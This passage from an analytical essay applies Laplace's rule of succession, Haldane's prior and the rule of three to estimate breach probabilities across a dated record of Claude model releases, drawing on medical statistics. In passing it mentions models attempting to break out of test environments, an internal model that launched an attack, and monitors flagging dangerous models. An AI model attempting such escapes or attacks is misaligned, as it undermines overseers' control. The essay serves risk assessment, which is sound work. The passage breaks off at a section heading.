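The same uncertainty makes failures cluster. The expected number of failures in the next 12 generations is 12 × 1/14, or 0.86, but the chance of any failure is only 48%. If there is at least one, the expected number is about 1.8. A first failure is evidence that p was higher than it seemed, so an assessor should not treat it as isolated bad luck.

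With the real record of three failures in 29 releases, the uniform prior gives a 76% chance of at least one failure in the next 12. Anthropic's latest 12 releases took less than six months. The 76% figure leaves out the precautions the company has added to its tests since July, so it may well be too high.

### The chance that no generation ever fails

Some people want to know whether a developer can keep going without ever having a failure, not just whether its next release will be clean. Zabell discusses a version of the rule for a fixed total of N trials, often credited to the English philosopher C. D. Broad. In 1918 Broad considered balls drawn without replacement from an urn with an unknown mixture of black and white. If every possible number of black balls is equally likely, and the first m draws are all black, the chance that the next is black is (m + 1)/(m + 2), whatever the size of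 the urn. Two Swiss mathematicians, Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier, had found this in 1799, and a Scottish bishop found it again in 1853.

The chance that all N trials are clean, given that the first m were, is

(m + 1)/(N + 1)

If every possible number of failures from 0 to N is equally likely, the chance of no failures in N generations is 1/(N + 1). By the same reasoning, the chance of none in the first m is 1/(m + 1). Dividing the first by the second gives the chance that a developer with m clean generations reaches N without a failure, which is (m + 1)/(N + 1). After 12 clean generations, the chance of reaching 24 without a failure is 52%. The chance of reaching 50 is 25%, of reaching 100 is 13%, and of reaching 1,000 is 1.3%. The chance tends to zero as N grows.

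Philosophers long considered this a fatal defect. The German philosopher Bobek used Laplace's rule to calculate that the sun has at most a 2/3 chance of rising every day for the next 4,000 years, a figure Zabell corrects to 0.56. Jeffreys wrote that such low confidence "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's". De Morgan accepted the consequence and insisted that no finite experience makes it probable that the future will always match the past.

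De Morgan's position is more plausible for AI developers than for the sunrise. Few people would be surprised if a company that kept releasing models indefinitely eventually had a breach. The result also follows from the prior. When N is 100, treating all 101 possible totals as equally likely gives "no failures" a starting chance below 1%, and 12 clean generations raise it only to 13%.

### Putting weight on a failure probability of zero

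If models might never fail, the prior has to give that possibility its own weight. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) traces the first rule that does this to a 1932 paper by the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane. Haldane's prior puts half its weight on p = 0, meaning no chance of failure, and spreads the other half evenly over all possible values of p, as in Laplace's rule.

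Twelve clean generations are certain if p is zero and have probability 1/13 if it isn't, so they multiply the odds that p is zero by 13. Starting from even odds, the chance that p is zero rises to 13/14, or 93%. The next generation can fail only if p is not zero, which now has probability 1/14, and in that case it fails with probability 1/14. Its chance of failing is therefore 1/196, or 0.5%. The chance of at least one failure over the next 12 generations falls from 48% to 3.4%.

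A smaller weight w on zero gives the next generation a failure chance of

(1 − w)/((n + 2)(nw + 1))

If the prior probability w that the failure rate is zero is 10%, the estimate after 12 clean generations is 2.9%. If w is 1%, the estimate is 6.3%. Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that Haldane printed the formula with 1 in place of 1 − w. This must be a slip, since it would allow failures even when w is 1. At w = ½, the misprint would double the estimate.

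#### Can an assessor of AI models defend it?

There is a case for putting some weight on a failure chance of zero. Zabell argues that leaving zero out isn't neutral, because it amounts to certainty that a developer who carried on for ever would eventually fail. Davidson similarly reserves 10% to 20% of his weight for the possibility that nobody can build the AI he is forecasting.

But 50% is very hard to defend. Wagenmakers and colleagues use the example of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have checked about 2 × 10¹⁸ cases and found no exception. The conjecture is either true of all even numbers or false, so it makes sense to give its truth a definite probability. Nothing comparable rules out failure in a developer's models. The developer changes its methods from one model to the next, and even its safest model runs in an environment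 that somebody may have misconfigured.

The best argument for estimating a zero chance of failure is that a model is too weak to do the harm in question. This may justify a zero for an early chatbot with no tools, but not for a more capable successor.

Even the figure of 13/14 depends on the assessor's prior for nonzero failure rates. A uniform prior gives weight to high failure rates, such as one half, which 12 clean generations make very unlikely. Suppose the other half of the weight instead follows Beta(1, 9). The 12 clean generations then favour a zero rate by a factor of only 7/3, and its probability rises to 70% instead of 93%. The next model's chance of failing is 1.4%, nearly three times Haldane's figure.

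Putting the 50% on exactly zero also makes the assessor's beliefs brittle, since a single failure rules zero out. An assessor who really means "very unlikely" could put the 50% on p = 1/1,000 instead. After 12 clean generations, this value would have a probability of 93%, the same as zero had. One failure after that would lower it to about 15%, which still allows that a very safe developer was unlucky. For breaches by Claude models, zero is already ruled out, because three releases have failed.

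### What counts as a unit of exposure

Laplace's rule needs a number of trials, and the assessor has to decide what counts as a trial. A record of twelve generations could also be counted as 24 half-generations or 600 days. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, give the example of a region that has had no earthquake in ten years. A seismologist who counts the decade as one trial puts the chance of an earthquake in the next decade at 1/3, while one who counts ten separate years puts it at 10/21, or 48%. They have unknowingly used different priors. Before any data, the first gave a quiet decade a 1/2 chance, and the second gave it 1/11.

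#### Finer slices of the same record

This effect is small for the next generation alone. If an assessor splits each generation into k equal parts, the record has 12k clean parts and the next generation adds k more. The chance that the next generation fails is then k/(13k + 1). This is 7.1% for k = 1, 7.4% for k = 2 and 7.6% for k = 10, and it approaches 1/13, or 7.7%, as k grows.

Sevilla and Erdil take the same limit to get a rule that doesn't depend on the size of the slices. After an observation period T with no failure, the chance of at least one failure in a further period t is

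1 − 1/(1 + t/T)

With T = 12 generations and t = 1 this is 1/13, which agrees with the limit. If the period contains S failures and the assessor chose its start without looking at the failures, the chance of no failure in the next t is (1 + t/T)^−(S + 1). Sevilla and Erdil derive this formula by assuming that failures arrive at an unknown constant rate, using a prior that stays the same whether time is measured in days or years, and adding one imaginary failure.

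For the Claude record, counting days gives nearly the same answer as counting releases. There were 984 days from Claude 3 Opus to 9 November 2026, with one release every 34 days on average, and three releases failed. The time-based rule gives a 12.7% chance of another failed release in the next 34 days, and Laplace's rule gives a 12.9% chance that the next release fails. Sevilla and Erdil say the two should be similar once there are three or more occurrences.

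#### Units that grow

The estimate changes far more when the unit grows over time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that Sevilla directs, reports on its *Trends in AI* dashboard that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Suppose total compute grows at that rate and each unit carries the same small chance of leading to a failure. The running total will be five times as large in a year, so next year's exposure is four times all past exposure, t/T is 4, and the rule gives 1 − 1/5 = 80%. Elsewhere Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold growth, which would put the answer between 75% and 83%.

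An assessor standing at the twelfth clean Claude release, on 15 October 2025, could have reached any of these forecasts for the following year:

| Unit of exposure | Clean record so far | Following year | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar days | 594 | 365 | 38% |
| Named releases | 12 | 15 | 54% |
| Training compute | 1 | 4 | 80% |

The release figure uses hindsight, because nobody knew in October 2025 that Anthropic would speed up to 15 releases in a year. At its earlier pace it would have made about seven, and the release-based forecast would have been close to the one based on days.

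The right unit depends on how failures happen. If they come from the ordinary hazards of running a model among outsiders, time or the number of test runs is sensible. Training compute is sensible only if a model trained with five times as much compute has roughly five times the hazard, and nobody has shown that. Davidson prefers to count each percentage increase in compute as a trial, so that going from 1 to 2 units counts as much as going from 100 to 200. If compute grows fivefold every year, it doubles about 2.3 times a year, and the forecast is the same as for calendar time. An assessor's choice between 38% and 80% therefore depends on whether the hazard grows with the amount of compute or with its logarithm.

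The 80% also deserves less trust than the other figures because the forecast period is much larger than the record. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using their rule when the record T is much smaller than the forecast period t, since the estimated chance of failure then approaches 100% whatever the true failure rate. Here t/T is 4, so the estimate comes mostly from the single imaginary failure in the prior. The compute calculation is still a useful check against treating a clean record as a long one. If the hazard does follow compute, twelve clean generations cover only a fifth of the exposure that the developer will have built up a year from now.

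### Running the rule along the Claude record

An assessor can test the rule on the Claude record by applying it before each release and comparing the forecast with what happened. With a uniform prior and no earlier releases to count, the rule gives the first release, Claude 3 Opus, a 1/2 chance of failure. If no release fails, the chance falls to 1/3 for the second, 1/4 for the third, and so on. After 13 clean releases, the forecast for the fourteenth was 1/15, or 6.7%. The fourteenth, Opus 4.6, was the first to fail.

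The Jeffreys prior would have given Opus 4.6 a 3.6% chance of failing and Beta(1, 9) a 4.3% chance. Haldane's prior, with half its weight on zero, would have given 0.4%. The forecast also depends on what the assessor counts as a generation:

| Record | Clean generations before the first failure | Forecast for the one that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Named releases since Claude 1.0 | 22 | 1/24 = 4.2% |
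| Named releases since Claude 3 Opus | 13 | 1/15 = 6.7% |
| Named releases since Sonnet 3.7, when cybersecurity tests began | 7 | 1/9 = 11.1% |
| Version numbers | 6 | 1/8 = 12.5% |
| Whole-number generations | 1 | 1/3 = 33.3% |

The longest record gave the most reassuring forecast, but only because it counted the early releases that had never faced a cybersecurity test.

The forecasts kept falling after the first failure because nobody had yet discovered the breaches. The table compares the forecast an assessor would have made at launch with the forecast the rule gives if every failure counts from the release that caused it.

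| Release | Forecast at the time | Forecast with today's knowledge | Known breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (14th) | 6.7% | 6.7% | Yes |
| Opus 4.7 (17th) | 5.6% | 11.1% | Yes |
| Mythos 5 (20th) | 4.8% | 14.3% | Yes |
| Fable 5.1 (23rd) | 12.5% | 16.7% | No |
| Opus 5.5 (25th) | 15.4% | 15.4% | No |
| Next release (30th) | 12.9% | 12.9% | |

Each of the three models that failed had a lower forecast at launch than the one before. By the time Mythos 5 came out, the forecast was a third of what it should have been.

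Even with today's knowledge, the forecasts were systematically wrong. They add up to 2.25 expected failures in the first 13 releases, which had none, and 0.87 in the next seven, which had three. For the nine releases since then they add up to 1.4, and so far none has a known breach, though some may still come to light. The early forecasts were too high because the rule starts at 50%. The rule also assumes that p never changes, so it adjusts slowly when conditions do. Its forecasts were too low when failures arrived because they still gave weight to the 13 clean releases.

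The whole record also gives a rough score for each prior, which is the probability the prior gave to this exact sequence of 26 clean releases and three failures. Beta(1, 9) scores 3.3 times as high as the uniform prior, the Jeffreys prior about the same as the uniform, and Haldane's prior half as high as the uniform. Haldane's forecast for Opus 4.6 was badly wrong, but it had predicted the 13 earlier clean releases much better than the other priors, and after the first failure it gives the same forecasts as the uniform prior. A ratio of 3.3 is only mild evidence for starting at 10% instead of 50%, and 29 releases from one developer can't settle which prior to use for another developer.

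## Bounding the failure probability after a clean record: the rule of three

Laplace's rule gives a single estimate of the failure probability, but an assessor who has to defend a decision will also want to know how high that probability could plausibly be. For a record with no failures, a short calculation gives an upper bound without using a prior.

### Deriving the bound

If each generation fails independently with probability p, the chance that n generations in a row are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 12 generations, this chance is 7% when p is 20% and 1.4% when p is 30%. Somewhere in between it drops to exactly 5%, and any higher p would make the clean record more surprising than that. To find the value, we solve

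(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and get p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For n = 12 this is 22.1%, the exact 95% bound.

The rule of three approximates this. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. For 12 generations the rule gives 25%. The rule always overestimates p, because ln(1 − p) is further from zero than −p, and the error grows with p. For three clean generations, the rule gives 100% and the exact formula gives 63%. For two, the rule gives an impossible 150%.

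A Bayesian analysis with a uniform prior on p gives a similar bound. After n clean generations, the posterior probability that p exceeds x is (1 − x)ⁿ⁺¹. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for x gives 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)), or 20.6% for n = 12. This is the exact bound for n + 1 clean generations, so the uniform prior has the same effect as adding one clean generation to the record.

| After 12 clean generations | Upper bound | Meaning |
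|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | 25.0% | An approximation to the exact 95% bound |
| Exact, 95% | 22.1% | With any higher p, a record this clean would have less than a 5% chance |
| Exact, 99% | 31.9% | With any higher p, a record this clean would have less than a 1% chance |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 20.6% | Given the prior and the record, there is a 95% chance that p is lower |

Statistical software may report a different upper bound. GraphPad's *The meaning of 95% confidence when the numerator is zero* explains that the company's program Prism leaves a 2.5% chance of error above the interval even when there can be none below it. The "95%" interval is then a 97.5% interval, and its upper limit for 12 clean generations would be 26.5%.

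#### The usual misreading

In *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, Cook (2010) derives the rule by both frequentist and Bayesian arguments and notes that only the Bayesian version permits a statement about the probability that p is below some value. People often misread the exact bound as such a statement, taking it to mean that there is a 95% chance that p is below 22.1%.

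The difference can be large. Suppose an assessor starts out 95% sure that a developer's methods are poor, with a 30% chance of failure per generation, and gives the other 5% to good methods, with a 5% chance of failure. After 12 clean generations, the assessor should still put a 33% chance on the methods being poor, in which case p is 30%, well above the exact bound of 22.1%. The bound is the same whatever the assessor believed beforehand, because it depends only on the record.

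### The rule in medicine

Hanley and Lippman-Hand named the rule of three in a 1983 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Their examples included a surgeon with a perfect record and an airline that had never had a fatality. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember the rule, but only for records of more than 30 cases.

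Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule of three to published series of keyhole operations to remove the appendix or gallbladder. None of the reports mentioned a major blood vessel injury that cost a patient a limb or their life, but the bounds still ranged from 0.4% to 12%. The 12% bound came from a series of only 25 patients, twice the length of the running example. Eypasch and colleagues called it premature or even irresponsible to recommend a technique based on one such study. They also warned that a higher bound from a smaller series does not mean the operation is more dangerous. Likewise, a new developer with three clean releases has a bound of 63% because there is little evidence about it, not because its models are worse.

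The rule is restricted to more than 30 cases only because it is a less accurate approximation for smaller records. With 20 cases the rule gives 15% and the exact formula 14%, and with 12 the gap is three percentage points. In 1997 Jovanovic and Levy proposed 3/(n + 1) as an approximation to the Bayesian bound with a uniform prior, which gives 23.1% for 12 clean generations. In a 2002 letter, Richard Browne suggested 3/(n + 1.7), which gives 21.9% and stays within about 1% of the exact bound for any n of 3 or more. But Browne misprinted the exact formula, with 0.95 in place of 0.05, and an assessor who copied it would get a bound of 0.4% for the same 12 generations. The correct formula can be calculated in a spreadsheet, so these approximations are unnecessary.

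### How many clean generations a bound requires

By the same formula, a developer needs at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p₀) clean generations, rounded up, to show with 95% confidence that p is below a target p₀. The table compares Anthropic's average pace since Claude 3 Opus, one named release every 34 days, with that of a developer releasing two models a year.

| Target for p | Clean generations needed | Years at one release every 34 days | Years at two releases a year |
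|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 1.3 | 7 |
| 10% | 29 | 2.7 | 14.5 |
| 5% | 59 | 5.5 | 29.5 |
| 1% | 299 | 28 | 150 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 279 | about 1,500 |

A 1% failure probability is not especially low, since at Anthropic's pace it would mean about a 10% chance of at least one failure each year. Showing from the record alone that the probability is no higher than 1% would take 28 years, and it would be unreasonable to pool models from the first and last of those years.

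A safe developer can also miss the target by bad luck. If a developer's true failure probability is 1%, it has about a 75% chance of completing 29 clean generations. It would therefore miss the 10% target about one time in four, even though its true failure probability is a tenth of that target.

### What one failure does to the bound

If s of the n generations failed, the exact bound is the value of p at which the chance of s or fewer failures is 5%. For one failure in 12, the equation is

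(1 − p)¹² + 12p(1 − p)¹¹ = 0.05

The first term is the chance of no failures and the second is the chance of exactly one, which could fall in any of 12 places. The solution is 33.9%.

| Failures in 12 generations | Estimate from Laplace's rule | Exact 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1% | 22.1% |
| 1 | 14.3% | 33.9% |
| 2 | 21.4% | 43.8% |
| 3 | 28.6% | 52.7% |

A developer with one failure in 12 generations needs eight more clean ones to bring its upper bound on p back below 22.1%. With one failure, showing that p is below 10% takes 46 generations instead of 29, and showing that it is below 1% takes 473 instead of 299.

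#### The Claude record before and after the disclosures

The Claude record shows how quickly a bound can move when people look for failures, as Anthropic did in July and August 2026.

| Date | Named releases | Known failures | Estimate from Laplace's rule | Exact 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2025 | 12 | 0 | 7.1% | 22.1% |
| 29 July 2026 | 22 | 0 | 4.2% | 12.7% |
| 30 July 2026 | 22 | 2 | 12.5% | 25.9% |
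| 9 September 2026 | 24 | 3 | 15.4% | 29.2% |
| 9 November 2026 | 29 | 3 | 12.9% | 24.6% |

The bound doubled between 29 and 30 July, although no new model had come out. The 12.7% bound was lower than the share of the 22 releases that had already failed, which was 3, or 13.6%. With all three failures marked, the bound for those 22 releases would have been 31.6%.

The bound missed because of failures that nobody had found yet, not because of the one-in-twenty chance of error in a 95% bound. That 5% allows only for luck in how many generations fail. The correction for late detection also works for bounds. If d is again the chance that a failure has become known, the equation becomes (1 − pd)ⁿ = 0.05. With d at one half, the bound on 29 July would have been 25.5%, close to the figure a day later. The same correction raises the bound for 12 clean generations from 22.1% to 44.2%.

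The bound also depends on which releases are counted. For the 16 releases from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 5 alone, it is 41.7%. All of these bounds assume that the releases share one failure probability. What the bounds cover if that probability varies between releases is a separate problem.

### Should the assessor use an informed prior instead?

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues that an assessor who knows something about the risk should put that knowledge into a prior instead of relying on the rule of three. In an example taken from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, an established contrast agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and 167 patients have received a new agent without a reaction. The rule of three puts the new agent's risk at up to 1.8%, twelve times that of the established one.

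Nobody who knew about the old agent would consider 1.8% likely. Winkler and colleagues therefore chose a prior whose average was the old agent's risk, 0.15%, and which gave a 95% chance that the new agent's risk was below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, the average fell to 0.022% and the 95% credible bound fell to 0.11%. They also tried more and less confident priors with the same average, and none gave a bound above 0.4%.

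They also showed that supposedly neutral priors give different results when there are no failures. For ten clean trials, the common symmetric priors give 95% bounds from almost zero to 23.8%. All of them put half their weight on failure probabilities above one half, an assumption no radiologist would make about a contrast agent.

This is a strong case against treating the uniform prior as objective, but the contrast-agent example also shows how much an informed prior can add to the data. If the new agent's true risk were 0.15%, the same as the old one's, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no reaction in 167 patients, so the clean record is only weak evidence that the new agent is safer. The average still fell almost sevenfold, because the prior put most of its weight on risks very close to zero and even weak evidence was enough to favour them.

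With 12 generations the effect is at least as large. For the same record, the 95% credible bound is 20.6% under the uniform prior, 14.5% under the Jeffreys prior, 13.3% under Beta(1, 9), and 2.7% under Haldane's prior, which puts half its weight on zero.

#### The letters and the reply

Later that year, Browne and Eddings wrote to the journal to defend methods that don't use a prior (*Comments by Browne and Eddings and Reply*). Browne offered his modified version of the rule to investigators who were unwilling to consider a prior. Winkler and colleagues replied that investigators with a small sample must think hard about the prior, because so few data points provide little information on their own. They wanted people to learn statistical reasoning rather than memorise simpler formulas.

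Wesley Eddings proposed reporting a support interval, which contains every value of p that makes the record at least 1/k times as probable as the best-fitting value does. For a clean record of n generations, its upper end is 1 − k^(−1/n), which equals the exact 95% bound when k = 20. Eddings calls k = 8 and k = 32 typical, and for 12 clean generations these give upper ends of 15.9% and 25.1%.

Unlike support intervals and Bayesian bounds, confidence bounds depend on when the assessor planned to stop sampling. Suppose that 12 generations are clean and the thirteenth fails. An assessor who had planned to study 13 generations gets an exact bound of 31.6%. One who had planned to continue until the first failure gets 22.1% from the same record, since the chance of waiting at least that long is (1 − p)¹². This matters for AI models because people tend to start calculating just after an incident.

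Winkler and colleagues agreed that researchers should report how well each value of p fits the data, but replied that anyone who has to make a decision still needs a prior. Other statisticians have also favoured Bayesian methods, though not always with informed priors. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, studied detectors that register no counts and found no acceptable solution in classical statistics. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, favoured the uniform prior among the neutral ones, partly because it is one of only two common choices that agree with the rule of three.

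For AI models, the best argument for keeping the exact bound is that the developer supplies the prior. Radiologists had years of data on the old contrast agent, and outsiders could check them. A developer's prior for its own models rests largely on evidence that outsiders can't see, and the developer has an interest in a low number. A regulator could sensibly ask for the exact bound as a common baseline, then ask the developer to justify any lower figure by stating its prior. A developer that knows its models well should still use that knowledge in its own decisions.

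### Reporting the estimate with the bound

Two records can have nearly the same estimate and very different bounds. Twelve clean generations give an estimate of 7.1% and a bound of 22.1%, while three failures in 60 generations give an estimate of 6.5% and a bound of 12.4%. Readers need both figures, because they would think the two failure probabilities about equally well understood if they saw only the estimates, and the first model much more dangerous if they saw only the bounds.

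In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson similarly argue that in hospitals a worst case alone is a poor guide to which of two procedures is safer. When nothing has gone wrong in n trials, they suggest estimating the risk as 2/(5n), which is 3.3% for 12 clean generations. In one of their examples, a hospital has had two serious incidents with 500 feeding tubes, a rate of 0.4%. It then has a radiologist check each tube's position and inserts 125 more without incident. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 2.4% for the new procedure, while their formula gives an estimate of 0.32%, which they read as a sign of improvement.

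That reading is too generous, because at the old rate of 0.4% the hospital would still have a 61% chance of inserting 125 tubes without incident. The clean record is therefore almost no evidence that the new check works. The two figures together show what the estimate alone does not, that the risk could be lower than before or several times higher.

#### When a high bound is not the cautious choice

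The bound can also mislead if an assessor uses it in a further calculation. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes a newborn who tested positive for a genetic disorder that affects about 1 in 250,000 babies. The test had given no positive results in 13,000 earlier babies, so nobody knew how often it raised false alarms. If it never did, the baby certainly had the disorder. At the rule of three's upper bound of 3 false alarms in 13,000, the chance that she had it was only 1.7%. Using the upper bound was cautious about false alarms but not about her illness, because a higher false-alarm rate makes a positive result weaker evidence of the disorder.

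They chose a prior with an average false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, which the 13,000 negative results lowered to 1 in 14,000. This gave a 5.3% chance that the baby had the disorder. She turned out to be healthy. They used the average of the posterior because the calculation needs the chance that the next case will be a false alarm, which is what that average gives.

The same mistake is possible when assessing a warning about an AI model. Suppose a monitoring system stayed silent through 12 harmless generations and raises an alarm about the thirteenth. Before the alarm, the assessor put a 5% chance on the model being dangerous, and the monitor never misses a dangerous model. Using the 22.1% bound as the false-alarm rate gives a 19% chance that the model is dangerous, while using the 7.1% estimate gives 42%.

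### Combining several risks

Some failures require two things to go wrong, for example a model that tries to break out of a test environment and an environment that lets it. Suppose the two are independent and each has a record of 12 clean trials. Multiplying the two Bayesian bounds gives 20.6% × 20.6%, or 4.2%, which is much more pessimistic than a 95% bound on the chance that both happen. With uniform priors, the true 95% bound is about 2%. The product can exceed 4.2% only if at least one of the probabilities is above its own bound and the other is not far below, and the chance of this is about 0.8%. Quigley and colleagues list this compounding of pessimism among the main defects of the rule of three. An assessor can instead multiply the two estimates of 1/14 to get 1/196, or 0.5%, because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages.

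Forecasts for several releases by one developer don't have this defect, since a single unknown p governs all of them. If p is at most 22.1%, the chance of at least one failure in the next three generations is at most 52.7%, and this is a proper 95% bound. Over the next 12 generations the bound is 95%, so the clean record barely limits the chance of a failure over a period as long as itself. The rule of three also doesn't limit how many failures could occur in that period. Tuyl and colleagues point out that people have wrongly taken 3 as an upper limit on the number of events in a second experiment of the same size, when it is a limit on the average number. With a uniform prior, the chance of four or more failures in the next 12 generations is 3.9%, and for long records the chance over an equally long period rises to about 6%.

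The overstatement is worst when an assessor splits one record into many kinds of failure. Suppose a developer has had 12 generations with no breach, no leak of its model and no failure of three other kinds. Each kind has a bound of 22.1%, and combining them as if they were independent gives a 71% chance of at least one failure at the next release. But the bound for a failure of any kind is also 22.1%, because none has occurred in the 12 generations. Laplace's rule has the same problem, because five separate uniform priors add five imaginary failures and raise the estimate from 7% to 31%. An assessor who cares about any of the five should count them as one kind of failure before calculating a bound.

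## What differences between generations do to the estimate and the bound

The 7.1% estimate and the 22.1% bound for 12 generations without a failure assume that every generation had the same failure probability. That is never quite true, and how much it matters depends on how the generations differ. If their probabilities vary at random around a stable average, both figures still hold. If the risk rises steadily, changes suddenly at the next release, or comes from a flaw that several releases share, the bound may be 50% or more for the same record.

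### Random variation

Suppose a developer's training is partly luck. Half of its generations have no chance of failing, half have a 20% chance, and nobody can tell which are which. Before release, each one has a 10% chance of failing as far as anyone knows, so the chance of 12 clean generations in a row is 0.9^12, or 28%, the same as if every generation had a 10% chance.

If each generation's failure probability comes independently from one distribution with average m, the outcomes are i.i.d. trials with failure probability m. In *Comments on the Bernoulli Distribution and Hilbe's Implicit Extra-Dispersion*, Griffith (2024) proves this for a single yes/no outcome whose probability follows a Beta distribution. The 22.1% bound therefore still holds for m, and it also applies to the next generation if that generation's failure probability comes from the same distribution.

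An assessor may prefer to say that each model had its own fixed failure probability, p₁ to pₙ, with no lottery behind it. The bound then applies to their average, p̄, because

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) ≤ (1 − p̄)ⁿ

The left side is the chance of a clean record. The inequality holds because averaging unequal failure probabilities raises that chance. Suppose two generations have unequal failure probabilities, a + d and a − d. The chance that both are clean is (1 − a − d)(1 − a + d) = (1 − a)² − d², which is less than (1 − a)². Replacing both probabilities with their average, a, therefore raises the left side without changing the overall average, and repeating this moves the left side up towards the right side. With 12 generations and an average above 22.1%, the right side is below 5%, so the chance of a clean record is too.

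Hoeffding (1956), in *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials*, showed that, for a given average probability of success, the number of successes varies most when all the trials have the same probability. Tang and Tang (2019), in *The Poisson Binomial Distribution*, give the variance for n trials as np̄(1 − p̄) minus the sum of the squared gaps between each trial's probability pᵢ and the average p̄. The variance is 1.08 for twelve generations at 10%, and 0.96 for six at zero and six at 20%.

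The result mostly carries over to records with failures. *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability* (Bancal and Sekatski, 2022) derives the tightest possible bounds for the average of unequal probabilities. With no failures, its formula reduces to the exact bound used here. For 12 generations and a 95% bound, the usual formula is wrong only when eleven generations fail and one is clean, and the error is then only about a hundredth of a percentage point. The 24.6% bound for Anthropic's three failures in 29 releases is also a valid bound on the average failure probability of those releases.

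A bound on the average failure probability only weakly limits the probability for any single generation. If eleven generations had no chance of failing and one had a 95% chance, the average would be only 7.9%, and there would be a 5% chance of seeing no failures. So after 12 generations without a failure, an assessor working at the 95% level can't exclude the possibility that one particular release had a 95% chance of failing. The internal research model that stopped its attack in the original run but not in most reruns seems to have avoided failure by luck in this way.

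With fixed values, the average also covers only the 12 past generations. To extend it to the thirteenth, the assessor has to argue that the next model comes from the same source as the others.

#### What single outcomes hide

A record with one outcome per generation contains no information about how much the generations differ. Lecture notes for the University of Toronto's *Applied Statistics II* (2015) give the variance of the number of failures when one unit goes through m trials as

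m[p(1 − p) + ξp²(m − 1)]

where ξ measures how much the failure probability varies between units. With m = 1 the term with ξ vanishes, and the notes remark that nobody can then detect the extra variation. If each generation instead went through ten separate deployments, the developer with half its generations at zero and half at 20% would have a variance of 1.8 failures per generation. A developer with every generation at 10% would have 0.9, and a long enough record would show the difference.

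Differences in failure probability between generations don't affect the forecast for the next generation, but they do affect the forecast for a past generation that is still in service. Suppose the twelfth release had no failure and the developer plans to deploy it for another period just like the first. If all generations have the same failure probability, the chance that it fails this time is 7.1%, the same as for a new model. If some generations always fail and the rest never do, the chance is zero, because the release has already gone one period without failing. If the probabilities follow a Beta distribution with a + b = 1, the chance is 3.6%. The 12 clean outcomes fit all three cases equally well.

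Statisticians handle differences between generations with a hierarchical model. Each generation has its own failure probability, these probabilities come from a common distribution, and the mean and spread of that distribution have priors. When each generation has only one outcome, the model's estimate of the spread is the spread the assessor assumed.

Even in better-documented fields, a handful of groups is too few to determine how much the groups differ. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, reanalyses coaching programmes for an admissions test at eight schools. With a uniform prior on the spread between schools, the data supported a range of values below about 20 points. Two other priors also meant to be uninformative strongly constrained the estimate. Gelman notes that in such a model the data can never rule out a spread of zero. *Meta-analysis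 of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity* (2016), which concerns trials for rare diseases, calls the choice of this prior "critical" when studies are few, and recommends one that covers small to large differences.

An assessor could also estimate the spread from similar cases. *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) does this in genetics, where few studies have measured any given effect. It estimates the spread from many comparable effects and uses the result as a prior. Without such a prior, according to the paper, the estimated spread is often zero, which an assessor could misread as proof that the generations are alike. For AI models, the natural source would be minor misbehaviour, which happens often enough for a developer to measure its rate in every release. But nobody has shown that breaches vary between releases as much as minor misbehaviour does.

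### A steady trend

If each generation is somewhat riskier than the last, the old clean entries are weaker evidence about the next model. The hazard, h = −ln(1 − p), helps to work out how much weaker. Hazards add across trials, so the chance that several generations are all clean is e to the power of minus their total hazard.

Let h be the hazard of the next model, and suppose the hazard changes by a factor r at each generation. The latest past model then had a hazard of h/r, the one before it h/r², and the one k generations back h/rᵏ. The total for n past generations is h × N, where

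N = r⁻¹ + r⁻² + … + r⁻ⁿ

A clean record therefore has probability e^(−hN), the same as N clean generations that each have the next model's hazard, h. N is the effective number of generations and replaces n in the exact bound, which becomes 1 − 0.05^(1/N). With a uniform prior on the next model's failure probability, Laplace's estimate becomes 1/(N + 2).

| Change in hazard per generation, r | Effective number, N | Estimate | 95% bound | Bound if the clean record were endless |
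|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 67.8 | 1.4% | 4.3% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 25.4 | 3.6% | 11.1% | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 7.1% | 22.1% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 6.8 | 11.3% | 35.6% | 25.9% |
| 1.2 | 4.4 | 15.5% | 49.1% | 45.1% |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 25.1% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 33.3% | 95.0% | 95.0% |

If the hazard grows by a factor of r > 1 each generation, N can never exceed 1/(r − 1), however long the record. At 10% growth per generation, an endless clean record would count as only ten generations, fewer than the 12 in the running example. At r = 2, the latest generation supplies half the evidence that an endless record could contain.

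Because r measures the hazard's growth per generation, it depends on how often a developer releases models. At Anthropic's average pace of one release every 34 days, r = 1.2 means the hazard grows sevenfold in a year. If the hazard grew in proportion to training compute, roughly fivefold a year, r would be 1.16 and the bound 44% at Anthropic's pace. For a developer with two releases a year, r would be 2.24 and the bound 97.5%.

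#### A clean record can't supply r

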